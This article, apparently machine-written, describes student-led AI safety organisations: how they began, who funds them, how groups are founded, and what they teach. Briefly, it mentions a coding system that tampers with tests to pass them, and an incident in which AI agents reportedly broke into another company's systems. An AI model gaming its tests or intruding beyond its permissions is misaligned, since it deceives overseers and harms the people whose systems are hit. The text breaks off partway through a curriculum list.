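# Student-led AI safety organisations: origins, funding and influence on research and policy

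## What counts as a student-led AI safety organisation

Student-led AI safety organisations are groups in which students teach one another about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, do research on those dangers, or campaign for laws to reduce them. Most are clubs at a single university, and students have founded dozens of them since about 2022. A few are national groups that undergraduates or school pupils set up to lobby legislators. In autumn 2026, students walked out of class in protests that an outside campaign sponsored, which made it harder to say what counts as a student-led organisation.

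### Terms and main bodies

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The students in this movement worry mainly about catastrophic harm from very capable systems, such as one that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its developers can no longer control.

AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train modern systems by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, rather than writing their behaviour line by line. A coding system rewarded for passing tests may learn to write correct programs or to tamper with the tests, and the developer cannot tell which from the score alone.

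An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some people who build AI systems take this risk seriously. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a protest campaign web page from Irreplaceable, reproduces his remark. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, and there is no record of past cases to check it against.

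Many of the student groups grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available and that took shape about 15 years ago, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Its members compare causes by asking how many lives are at stake, how few people already work on the problem, and how much one more person or dollar would change. On those criteria, some came to rank AI alongside malaria or factory farming. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations from existing, and for years only a handful of researchers studied how AI might cause it. This reasoning holds only if the risk is more than negligible, which not everyone around the movement accepted at first. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist whom AFP interviewed at an EA conference, had found the turn to AI "a little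 bit off-putting" before he changed his mind. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis at present but that global health and development has received much more money for years.

*AI safety university groups*, an early essay on the movement's online forum, argues for student clubs on the grounds that the field needed many more people, students are still choosing their careers, and most students, even those interested in AI, had never heard of AI safety. People in the movement call this work field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of the people in a field rather than doing its research. Unlike a debating society, a campus group with this aim would like its members to change their career plans.

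Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder of these groups. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. *Open Thread 451*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many readers in the effective altruism (EA) movement, describes it as "a giant effective altruist funder". The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the wider EA movement without directing it, and took over the funding of EA groups from Open Philanthropy some years ago. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024, supports AI safety groups in particular. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its own programme for university groups and handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos. Coefficient Giving funds Kairos, most recently with $50 million for two years (Kairos, 2026). Campus groups deal with Kairos through Pathfinder, a fellowship that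 gives organisers (the people, usually students, who found or run a group) money, a mentor and contacts.

### Three kinds of organisation

A campus group is a club led by students at one university to work on AI safety or AI policy. The Michigan AI Safety Initiative is typical. Its stated mission is to build an AI safety community at the University of Michigan, launch students into careers in the field, and do research that makes AI catastrophes less likely. Careers come before research in that list, which fits the group's origins in field-building.

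Many student AI clubs are not AI safety groups. Yale had at least three AI clubs in 2025, which Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms* sorted by interest. Yale Artificial Intelligence Alignment is clearly a safety group, since it concentrates on long-term risks and runs a safety fellowship. The Yale Artificial Intelligence Association builds technical projects and is not a safety group. A third club, YAIPI, works on ethics and governance and is a borderline case. Pathfinder accepts AI policy groups as well as technical ones, but a club can discuss AI governance without addressing catastrophic risks.

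A youth advocacy organisation campaigns for laws and has no tie to any one university. Encode is the best-known example. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in 2020, while she was at secondary school in California, and it went on to lobby for state and federal AI bills. The word "student" becomes less accurate for such organisations over time, because they keep their founders and hire more staff, whereas a campus club replaces its leaders every year or two. Encode had professional policy staff by 2025, so calling it "founded by students" doesn't tell readers whether students still run it.

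Another case is the student protest sponsored by an outside campaign. Before the walkouts of 20 October 2026, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that organisers expected students from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and four other institutions to gather outside the Massachusetts State House. Irreplaceable was sponsoring the walkouts nationally, and the Massachusetts AI Action Network was sponsoring the Boston event. Irreplaceable describes itself as a new advocacy organisation for AI regulation, not as a student body. A walkout of this kind is an event with no members or constitution, and the host university's AI safety group may have no part in it. For instance, Irreplaceable listed the University of Michigan as a site, but that does not show that the Michigan AI Safety Initiative took part.

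### Led by students, staffed for students, aimed at students

Much of the later argument about these organisations concerns who really runs them, and people on both sides tend to conflate three different claims.

An organisation is student-led if students decide what it does, even if they receive outside help. According to Kairos's site for Pathfinder, the programme's fellows get advice from experienced organisers, and graduate students can apply for a stipend for the time they spend on their group. Who leads a group becomes clear when the students and the people who help them disagree and one side's view prevails.

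An organisation is staffed for students if outsiders do much of the organising. This became a practical question in 2026. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) describe a Kairos-funded plan to search LinkedIn, Discord servers and personal networks for students who might start a group, and to persuade them to do so. They would then help these students find co-founders, build a website and apply to Pathfinder. For especially promising groups, they also offer to "absorb organizing hours" by acting as "forward-deployed organizers", in person or through volunteers from other groups. Kairos itself also plans to fund regional organisers who would each serve several groups.

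Chin and Rodskog argue that universities without a group already have capable founders, who are held back by fear of public speaking, lack of time or not knowing that they could start one. If so, the initiative could have a large effect, because some groups would not exist without it. It seems that such groups can still be student-led, even if a critic would take the plan as a sign that the demand comes from outside the campus. Most clubs begin because somebody talked somebody else into it, and whether students lead a group depends much more on who makes the decisions afterwards. The forward-deployed organisers are a harder case. A first-year founder may be glad to have one of them book the room, and the group is still student-led. If the organiser also picks the readings, runs the discussion and plans the term, the students are no longer leading it.

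An organisation is aimed at students or young people if it seeks to reach or protect them. A clear example is the Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for parents, launched in May 2026 with an annual budget of $20 million. Its head is Bruce Reed, a former White House deputy chief of staff (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*). Despite the institute's name, young people do not run it. It also uses "AI safety" in a different sense, as it tests whether chatbots and AI toys are suitable for children, which is a separate concern from existential risk.

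The sponsored walkouts combined outside direction with students' own aims. Irreplaceable set the date and the central demand, a freeze on AI development, and its page let anyone sign up to host an event. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, an openly hostile article in a cryptocurrency news outlet, reports that Irreplaceable also advertised for paid organisers who would each coordinate about a dozen campuses. It cites a sceptic who called the campaign astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign that an organisation pays for and directs as if it had arisen among ordinary people. But students at Florida A&M University organised with Dream Defenders, a separate activist group, and had their own concerns. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reports that they were most concerned with AI surveillance, and that one student spoke about software that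 rejects job applicants. A national campaign aimed at students can therefore include local events that students lead, so who leads the campaign and who leads each event need to be established separately.

### Other campus opposition to AI

Most student anger about AI is unconnected to these organisations. El Espectador's *El movimiento contra la IA en las universidades está creciendo* describes growing resistance at universities from California to Sydney and Paris, much of it from the political left. Opponents cite environmental damage, workers' loss of power, military uses, and the fear that chatbots remove the effort through which people learn. Art students are among the sharpest critics, as are law students, who follow the copyright and privacy suits against AI companies. Teachers have a parallel movement. AAUP's *Principles for Refusing GenAI in education* (2026) objects to exploitative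 labour, the piracy of creators' work, bias, misinformation and rising emissions.

California State University (CSU), the largest public university system in the United States, has seen one of the longest of these fights. In early 2025, while its campuses were cutting jobs and closing departments, CSU signed a no-bid contract of about $17 million with OpenAI for an educational version of ChatGPT. The deal covered more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff, according to Higher Ed Dive. By March 2026, more than 3,000 people had backed a petition against renewal, including more than 1,600 CSU faculty, students and alumni, according to organisers' figures cited in *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). CSU still renewed the contract, for three years and $39 million.

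On 20 October a few dozen students at San Diego State University, part of the CSU system, marched to demand that the system cancel its contract with OpenAI. KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* reports signs about job losses, environmental harm from data centres, the use of AI by immigration enforcement and the Israeli military, and an OpenAI co-founder's donations to Donald Trump's causes. One marcher, an intern with the activist group Students for Quality Education, complained that many students can no longer write a paragraph. CSU responded that graduates will need to be fluent in AI. A 2025 CSU survey complicates that defence, since most students said they used ChatGPT but the vast majority of them used the free version, not the one CSU pays for. The march took place on the same day as the national walkout, but KPBS mentions no connection between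 them.

The two movements want different things. The marchers in San Diego object to paying for ChatGPT, and would still object if OpenAI could prove that it would never cause a catastrophe. Members of the Michigan AI Safety Initiative worry about the systems that AI companies will train next, and would still worry if every university cancelled its chatbot contract. AI safety groups also don't generally refuse to use AI. Pathfinder money, for example, can pay for computing power so that members can run experiments on AI models.

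Other student opposition to AI often forms without an organisation. Students at Transylvania University, a Kentucky college with fewer than 1,000 students, petitioned against $120,000 worth of ChatGPT and Gemini licences. A faculty discussion group supported the petition, but The Rambler's *Student-led group petitions the university to drop $120,000 contracts with AI companies* (2026) describes the campaign as "entirely student-led and organized". At an arts school in New Haven, Connecticut, nearly 200 pupils walked out after the school used AI to make a poster celebrating one of them. WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026) traces the plan to that pupil and a friend.

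These movements are sometimes much larger than the safety groups. The Luddite Club, which started among New York teenagers who wanted less technology in their lives, has roughly 40 chapters, according to Higher Ed Dive. Yale's alignment group admitted 25 students to its safety fellowship in autumn 2025, from a much larger number of applicants. These figures reflect different degrees of commitment, since completing a fellowship takes much longer than signing a petition.

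Coalitions still make the distinction harder to draw. For the October walkout, Irreplaceable partnered with organisations including the climate group Sunrise Movement, the union National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race, and its demands range from giving the public a say in how AI is used to halting systems that pose existential risks.

### How many groups there are

The best recent figures come from people who fund or start groups, and each counts something different.

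| What the figure counts | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities with a Pathfinder fellow | 51, in 11 countries (65 fellows) | Autumn 2025 | Kairos |
| Organisers in Pathfinder per semester | Over 100 | September 2026 | Kairos |
| Top 100 US universities with a group | 37 | July 2026 | Chin and Rodskog |

The autumn 2025 figure, from Kairos's own description of its programmes, is the closest to a count of funded groups. The newer figure of over 100 is a count of organisers, and a group can have several. If the 2025 ratio of fellows to universities still holds, 100 organisers would represent just under 80 universities. Both figures exclude groups that Kairos doesn't support. Chin and Rodskog's figure includes groups regardless of who funds them, but it covers only leading American universities. They compiled their list by hand for a project in which they argue that there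 are too few groups.

University registers are another way to count these organisations, and can be precise for a single campus. UC San Diego (2025) records that its club, AI Alignment at UC San Diego, was formed on 10 September 2025, and lists the club's purpose, principal members and university adviser. Registration shows that a university recognises a club, but not that its members still meet. It also doesn't normally make the club a legal entity that can receive a grant, so many groups use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that holds and spends the money for them.

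Counts can differ over whether a university has a group, as they might for the University of Pennsylvania. Chin and Rodskog listed it in July 2026 as lacking one. Three weeks later, *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!* (Hazem and galchen2, 2026) announced that two second-year students were reviving a group that had been active until late 2024. The students had two mentors, were about to start Pathfinder, and were still trying to regain access to the old group's email account and its page on the university's list of clubs.

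## How the groups began and how a new one is founded

Students first met to discuss AI safety inside EA clubs, which existed at more than 80 universities by 2022, according to *AI safety university groups*. Separate AI safety clubs became common only that year, after EA organisers noticed that many students curious about AI had no interest in joining an EA club.

### A course on human extinction

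Stanford's group began with two professors. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, wrote to Paul Edwards, whom he had never met, to ask if he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards, who had spent decades studying climate change and nuclear war, said yes immediately. They developed the course in 2018 and first taught it in spring 2019. A year later it had about 100 students, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). The course covered pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and uncontrollable AI.

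Edwards expected students to worry about AI surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. Some worried more that AI could become as smart as humans and destroy humanity, according to a Washington Post report that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted in July 2023. So at least some students had this concern before Stanford had an AI safety club.

In May 2020 Luby and Edwards launched the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which paid undergraduates $7,500 each for summer research projects. Luby recalled that Open Philanthropy and someone from effective altruism, "maybe Kuhan", had contacted them before the launch. He meant Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the president of Stanford's effective altruism club, who helped design the summer programme. Open Philanthropy had granted $250,000 for the professors' work in December 2019, according to its grant page, *Stanford University*.

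Jeyapragasan told The Stanford Daily that the summer programme had received scores of detailed applications, and that more of them were about climate change than any other topic, including AI. SERI later ran an introductory reading group on AI safety, alongside others on biosecurity and the social sciences, according to Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*.

### The wave of 2022

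A ready-made reading list made it much easier to start a group. In January 2021 Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, created a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) EA Cambridge, a group in England, ran the course online for students anywhere. Organisers no longer needed the expertise to choose readings themselves, and a student too busy to lead a discussion could advertise the Cambridge version instead.

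In the first half of 2022, nine university groups ran the course themselves, including groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Georgia Tech and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. *AI safety university groups* also lists Warwick, Imperial College and the London School of Economics among the places with substantial AI safety activity that year. Most of the groups it names were still EA clubs. Even then, the Oxford and Cambridge groups had help from full-time staff who had already graduated.

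Harvard's group began in spring 2022, after a semester of general outreach about existential risk. Organisers had given away copies of *The Precipice*, a book on the subject, and held weekly dinners. One founder then individually emailed students known to be interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022) reports more than 15 active members after three months. Only students considering a career in AI alignment could join. Members met for dinner on Monday evenings and read silently for about half of each two-hour meeting, so nobody had to prepare. The founder credits the earlier outreach with much of the group's success, so a student who copied only the Monday meetings would probably have started more slowly.

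That autumn, the Harvard team and its new sister group, MIT AI Alignment, grew from about 15 students reading papers together into two large organisations. Their introductory course attracted over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130, of whom about 60 were still attending near the end of term. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* attributes this partly to messages that presented alignment as an interesting technical problem rather than a way to do good. The growth also took more than a dozen people each giving over ten hours a week, and several organisers working on the groups almost full-time.

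MIT lost far more participants than Harvard. The organisers were unsure why, but suspected MIT's later start, its lack of an office and the smaller number of friends who had signed up together. Most people who took the course did not become members. Nyandoro reports in *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team Amid Concerns Over Increasingly Powerful AI Models* (2023) that the Harvard group had 35 Harvard and MIT students in March 2023. It later changed its name to the AI Safety Student Team. In *Are we cooked?* (2026), an account of a workshop that the Harvard and MIT groups hosted, edwardf8 still counts them among the largest in the campus network.

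The 2022 wave of groups seems to have spread mostly through a small circle of students and recent graduates who copied what had worked elsewhere. Jeyapragasan, from the Stanford EA club, helped organise the Harvard and MIT retreats that autumn. The founder of Stanford's AI safety group credited his plan to organisers at Georgia Tech and Harvard.

### Stanford AI Alignment and its tree

Gabriel Mukobi, a computer science student, had campaigned for meat alternatives before he joined Stanford's EA club. At first he found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity, but he changed his mind as AI systems improved. In spring 2022 he and the club's other organisers decided to move most of its AI activities into a new group, Stanford AI Alignment.

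Mukobi, in *The Tree of Life* (2022), gives two reasons for starting an AI alignment group separate from the effective altruism (EA) club. When the club advertised a dinner with an alignment speaker, many students came whom the organisers had never met, and some of them had heard of the club's introductory EA course but decided not to apply. Meanwhile, some existing members felt that the club had become all about AI. With a separate group, students could learn about alignment without signing up for EA, and the EA club could go back to comparing causes.

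The post includes a diagram of how the new group would turn students into AI safety professionals. Mukobi calls it "a tree if you squint". Height represents how much time a student has put in, and width represents the number of people:

- The soil is the pool of students who might be interested. Organisers would reach them through email lists and short talks at the start of classes, and then offer an introductory session with free food and books.
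- The roots are reading groups, which Mukobi calls a funnel. He expected many students to find out here that they did not want to work on AI safety, and did not count this as a failure.
- The trunk is a programme for "core members", with regular one-to-one meetings, weekly work sessions and invitation-only retreats. Its purpose was to get each of them a job in the field.
- The branches are the professionals and former members who would come back to advise students and tell them about vacancies.

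Mukobi also estimated the labour required. In a ten-hour week, an organiser could lead two reading groups of eight students each (four hours), hold five half-hour meetings with core members (two and a half hours) and run one event (three and a half hours). Four organisers could therefore support 64 readers and 20 core members. He advised against trying this at universities that had neither an established EA group nor at least four part-time organisers, which would have ruled out most universities.

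Mukobi wrote in the plan that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", a sentence that later attracted criticism. By "unaligned" he meant professors who did not think alignment was worth working on, and he thought that building a public community among them could damage the group's reputation. The Washington Post quoted the sentence but left out two qualifications. Organisers could still ask these professors for a few minutes at the start of a class, and the policy would last only until the group had a more solid reputation.

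Read with its qualifications, the policy looks more like a new club's nervousness than an attempt to hide from the faculty. Stanford AI Alignment also had ties to the university. Its seminar counted for course credit, and SERI, which two professors led, sponsored a student group. But the policy had a drawback, because professors who thought the field was a waste of time were also the people most likely to find mistakes in its arguments. Edwards made a similar complaint about the online forums where students read and discussed alignment research, calling them "an alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". *AI safety university organizing* (2024), which collects the opinions of organisers from 13 groups, says with high confidence that most large groups were doing too little outreach to faculty.

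About 100 students had completed the group's introductory and intermediate discussions by mid-2023, according to the Anchorage Daily News. In a note added to his post in June 2023, Mukobi called the first year "quite successful" but warned that the group had moved a long way from some of the original plans. The tree therefore shows other organisers what one founder intended, but it is not a tested method.

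### Growth before and after ChatGPT

The student movement was already growing before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By then the number of groups had roughly doubled within months, and Harvard and MIT had recruited their 230 applicants.

| When | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 16 groups | Groups with substantial AI safety activity, including EA clubs | *AI safety university groups* |
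| November 2022 | About 30 groups | The same | *AI safety university groups* |
| Mid-2023 | About 20 campuses | US and European campuses where AI safety groups had appeared in the previous 18 months | Anchorage Daily News |
| 2024 | About 70 groups | AI safety university groups worldwide | *AI safety university organizing* |

The apparent fall in 2023 probably reflects a difference in definition, because the 2022 counts include EA clubs that ran AI courses. The rise to about 70 is more likely to be real, even though the counts are rough.

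ChatGPT did help with recruitment. In March 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Mukobi emailed Stanford's student lists saying that people were starting to notice the consequences of AI progress. Two months later Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, left Google to warn about AI, and Mukobi heard students discussing AI safety in the halls of the computer science building. But Open Philanthropy had also begun to pay student leaders through a new fellowship, and organisers had more experience to share. It isn't possible to tell from the counts how much each of these contributed.

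Groups also appeared beyond the original American and English centres. A founder at the University of Buenos Aires, commenting on *AI safety university organizing*, described recruiting through AI classes and a paper-reading club. The AI Safety Initiative Groningen, in the Netherlands, has drawn students from law as well as computer science. About a third of the people on its team page were studying law, and several of them led its AI governance work or taught in it.

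Since Kairos took over the funding of most groups in 2025, new organisers have usually got help through Pathfinder. Kairos says that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, and that applications across Kairos's programmes rose sharply in 2026. Many applicants said they became interested because of Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, or the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

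### How a student founds a group

A new group needs a founder who already knows something about AI safety, and such a person can be hard to find at a university with no group to teach it. The founders of UBC AI Safety, at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, got help from outside their university. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* (2025), Lucy and Josh describe attending a three-day workshop near San Francisco in May 2024, where organisers from other universities convinced them that starting a group was achievable. They went home and founded one for their final year as undergraduates.

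They then needed other organisers. Most people they asked could not suggest anyone, but they soon put together a team of four through events, the local EA club and online chat groups. Over 50 people came to the team's launch event. Three offered to help, and two of those had joined the core team by the end of the year. Harvard's founder found organisers more easily because a semester of outreach had already identified the interested students.

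Official recognition is optional but useful. Lucy and Josh decided not to register their group as a university club because of the paperwork, then struggled all year to find rooms. They recommend finding venues early, through a friendly professor if necessary. An adviser or supportive member of staff can also help in other ways. In Buenos Aires, a faculty member emailed students on the group's behalf, vouched for it and attended most of its sessions. Lucy and Josh found such support hard to get because they had little time and few professors at UBC clearly shared their concerns. AI Safety Initiative Groningen's *About us* presents the lack of an advisory body as a guarantee of free expression, although the group regularly consults professors and sceptics.

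The first programme is nearly always a reading group. The founder makes an application form, advertises to computer science students, and sorts applicants into small groups that meet weekly with a discussion leader. A prepared guide for discussion leaders makes this manageable for a beginner. The UBC group received 58 applications in its first term and accepted 32 people. In the second term it received only 26 applications, and the founders heard from other groups that such a drop is normal. A founder who starts in January may therefore get far fewer applicants than one who starts in September.

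Organisers have changed their minds about how openly to advertise their concern with catastrophic risks. In 2022, *AI safety university groups* suggested leaving "existential risk" out of publicity to appear more mainstream. Two years later, nine organisers at a workshop voted that advertising should mention catastrophic risks explicitly, with almost nobody against. UBC's experience supports the later view. Its founders, Lucy and Josh, welcomed people with any concern about AI, from deepfakes to extinction. They soon found that people worried mainly about extinction were always outnumbered, and that most members wanted to talk more about present-day harms, which was not why the two had started the group.

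Students often apply for funding before their group first meets. According to Topaz, who posted an earlier call for applications, Pathfinder accepts students who only plan to found a group, as long as they can explain the main risks of AI to a beginner. Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, the latest call, describes a form that takes about an hour, includes two recorded answers, and must be submitted separately by each organiser. The deadline was 28 July, too early for students who first think of founding a group at a club fair in September. Successful applicants heard by 3 August and started on 7 August.

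### Why groups fail to start, and why they stop

Chin and Rodskog argue that lack of time deters many possible founders. The work also tends to grow once a group exists. Lucy and Josh tried to do too much too quickly after their launch event, and their programmes took more time than planned even after they cut back. Choosing the readings and planning one session of their policy reading group took two to four hours a week, and about five people attended on average.

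Graduation is a more serious problem because it affects every group, however well run. Lucy and Josh knew from the start that they had one year, but still found it hard to identify successors. Only one participant from their first reading course wanted to lead discussions in the second. They eventually handed over to a new team. They advise other founders to approach their most engaged members early and have every organiser write down how to do their job. The organisers from 13 groups surveyed in 2024 also called succession a significant challenge.

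AI safety groups also lose organisers in a way that a chess club doesn't, because their purpose is to send capable people into AI safety work and the most capable person in the group is often its president. Mukobi left for graduate research after founding Stanford AI Alignment, and UBC's founders moved on to work in the field. Kairos is advertising for staff who will help "top organizers move into full-time AI safety work", and reports that some people in its programmes are dropping out of university to do so. These moves are a success for the field, but the groups then need new organisers. Having several experienced organisers at once seems to be the best protection. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, by Khire, yix and colleagues, has nine authors, at a university where organisers were already running reading groups in early 2022.

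### Searching for founders

On 16 July 2026, Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog announced the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a Kairos-funded plan to recruit founders. Only 37 of the top 100 American universities have a group, and they attribute this mainly to a lack of founders. They argue that a founder currently has to learn about AI safety without a local group, know that support exists, and be willing to start one alone. Few students meet all three conditions.

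Both men founded groups themselves, at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Santa Barbara. They ask readers to refer any suitable student, even if the chance of success is low, and hold a short call with each candidate to assess "mission alignment, AI safety context, agency, and availability". They also want to hear from students who aren't interested in AI safety, since they may know someone who is. The search began with American universities, but Chin said in a comment on his and Rodskog's announcement that it was likely to expand worldwide.

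Their diagnosis may be only half right, because some of the 36 priority universities they list as having no group have had founders before. At the University of Pennsylvania, two students are reviving a lapsed group. The Washington Post named New York University in 2023 as a campus with an AI safety group, and a commenter on the Harvard and MIT update had helped start a group at the University of Southern California in 2022. Chin and Rodskog may have missed a small group that still meets. But if these groups did collapse, the universities needed successors more than founders, and a newly recruited founder could leave them without a group again three years later.

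Even before the Seeding Initiative, it was doubtful that students started groups without outside encouragement. Open Philanthropy approached Luby before SERI existed, and UBC's founders got the idea at a workshop in the movement's own network. Kairos claims to have incubated more than 40 groups, and Tzu Kit Chan, an adviser to the Seeding Initiative, has seeded or mentored more than 50. Before 2026, students usually had to find the support network themselves, but now the network also searches for them systematically.

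However, recruiting a founder is much easier than recruiting an audience. At UBC, 58 people chose to apply for a weekly reading course. Free dinners certainly help attract applicants, but the demand for somewhere to discuss AI looks genuine, and a seeded group that nobody wants will soon have no members except its founder.

The stronger objection is that a group's focus on catastrophe is weak evidence of what students at its university were already worried about. Chin and Rodskog screen founders for mission alignment, so a student whose main worry is deepfakes or surveillance is less likely to get their help than one who worries about catastrophe. At UBC, where the founders let everyone in, most members preferred to discuss present-day harms. Lucy and Josh concluded that a group wanting to focus on catastrophic risks should start small and establish that focus before it expands, which is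 sensible advice for a founder with that purpose.

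## What a group does in a term, and what it teaches

Most AI safety groups build their term around an introductory reading group. Students apply in the first weeks and meet once a week, often over a free dinner. Afterwards, they can apply to become members or look for a research project. The groups at Harvard and MIT publish unusually full descriptions of each step, but they are among the largest groups and have their own offices. A newer group may offer little beyond the reading group.

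### From the first email to the last reading

Students often hear about a group through a university mailing list. In September 2022 Mukobi emailed Stanford's lists about Stanford AI Alignment's seminar and offered free boba tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. He wrote that AI that shared human values could bring "an amazing world free from diseases, poverty, and suffering", and that failure could bring human extinction. The Anchorage Daily News notes that he did not mention effective altruism or longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future should be a priority today. He was open about the seminar's subject, including the risk of extinction, but some students might still have wanted to know which movement the seminar came from.

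Students next fill in an application form. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, they had until 23 September 2026 to apply for an eight-week course that began the following week. Anyone could apply, but the organisers gave preference to MIT students and particularly encouraged people with machine learning experience. Beginners needed only curiosity and "a willingness to engage with hard, open questions".

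Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) has been stricter about technical knowledge. In 2024 it expected applicants to its technical course to know the basics of neural networks and of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, according to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. The group received over a hundred applications each semester and accepted about half. Its policy course has had similar numbers, according to AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*. That course does not require previous policy work, and past participants have come from law, public policy and political science as well as technical subjects.

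Another group, AISI, uses its *AI Safety Fellowship Application* to ask students for their degree and the subjects they know well, from statistics to object-oriented programming. The Harvard and MIT groups' published criteria for their introductory courses also concern background and interest, and don't require applicants to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics say, however, that some groups test for such beliefs in practice.

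At MIT, about ten students meet weekly in the group's office with two experienced members as facilitators. The summer version is online, with about six students and one facilitator. Harvard's meetings last two hours, and the organisers of its policy course try to group students with similar backgrounds. At Oxford, OAISI ran a six-week course in early 2025 for groups of five to eight. Everyone studied the same material for the first three weeks. Students had to compete for a place in the second half, when they specialised in technical work or governance.

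None of these courses assigns homework. Students at Oxford read everything during the session, as members of Harvard's first group did in 2022. This makes the course easier to combine with a degree, but it leaves much less time for the arguments. Eight two-hour meetings come to 16 hours, and Oxford's six come to 12. The online course that many groups took their material from was expected to take about 30 hours, including reading beforehand and a project, according to *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, written by a participant.

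People in the field worry about how much students absorb. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that participants may skim the readings and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some may notice that they are confused and believe the conclusions anyway. Reading during the meeting should reduce skimming, but a student who is confused and too polite to say so still needs a facilitator who notices.

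Groups seem to publish applicant numbers much more often than completion numbers. At Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022, more than half of those who enrolled had stopped attending by late in the term, so an acceptance rate of one half is a poor guide to how many people complete a course.

### Membership, retreats and research

A student who finishes the introductory course can apply for membership. At MIT, applicants should have completed the course or have equivalent experience, and they must live in the Boston area but don't have to be MIT students. The application takes about an hour and includes technical and non-technical questions. The executive board considers each application individually. Members can use the office at any hour, run experiments on the group's computing resources and join weekly discussions of current research.

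Harvard's group, AISST, says it has "a high bar for membership" and expects members to stay engaged. It reports around 95 members across Harvard College and the graduate schools, up from 35 in March 2023. If its two courses each admit about 50 students a semester, most people who take them probably never become members.

Each semester the Harvard and MIT groups take members to a weekend retreat with professors and people who work in AI safety. MIT AI Alignment says participants at past workshops replicated published papers and wrote from scratch a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. Outside term, the MIT group runs a bootcamp with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) for students comfortable with Python and introductory linear algebra. The bootcamp is meant to prepare them to reproduce machine learning papers themselves.

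Research is usually the next step, though some groups include it in the first course. AISI's participants finish with a project, which can range from a blog post to a paper for an academic workshop. Elsewhere, students often apply to outside programmes. One, run by CBAI, has offered fellows $8,000 for ten weeks of research, plus housing and up to $10,000 worth of computing. The fellows work in the same office as the Harvard and MIT groups.

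Research programmes are harder to get into than reading groups, and their selection is less predictable. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant describes applying to SPAR, a programme in which students work on a project with a mentor. About 18% of applicants to that round got in. The applicant was rejected from every project, then heard from two mentors who were surprised, because there had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked. After a conversation with Kairos, the applicant joined. The applicant also spent 22 hours applying to MATS, a better-known research programme, and did not get in. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a rejection can be weak evidence of a student's ability.

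Introductions to employers mostly happen informally. Guests at AISST's internal talks have included Chris Olah of Anthropic and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, and the group lists connections to leading AI safety organisations as a benefit of membership. MIT AI Alignment describes fellow members as future "collaborators, references, and future colleagues". MATS requires two references, so membership can help a student through the next round of selection regardless of what they have learned. MIT's group also says members and alumni have gone on to work at places including OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it is unclear whether they would have got there anyway.

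### The curriculum most groups started from

In *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, Ngo says he designed his course for people with a wide range of backgrounds. By October 2023, a guide from the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) listed his curriculum first, with a version for groups that preferred to do all the reading during the meeting. BlueDot Impact, which grew out of EA Cambridge, took over the online course.

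*AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, posted in October 2021, sets out the course's original structure. An optional first session introduced machine learning to people who knew little about it. The first half covered the reasons for worrying about AGI, starting with what AGI is, and the second half covered proposed technical solutions. Each week had core readings, discussion prompts and a choice of two exercises. After seven weeks, participants spent several more weeks on a project of their own.

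By early 2023 the last four weeks, as the participant's summary lists them, were these:

- Week 4 was on breaking tasks down. A person can't easily check an AI system's summary of a long book, but can check summaries of single pages, and then a summary of those summaries. Researchers hope to supervise AI on difficult work this way. They call the general problem scalable oversight.
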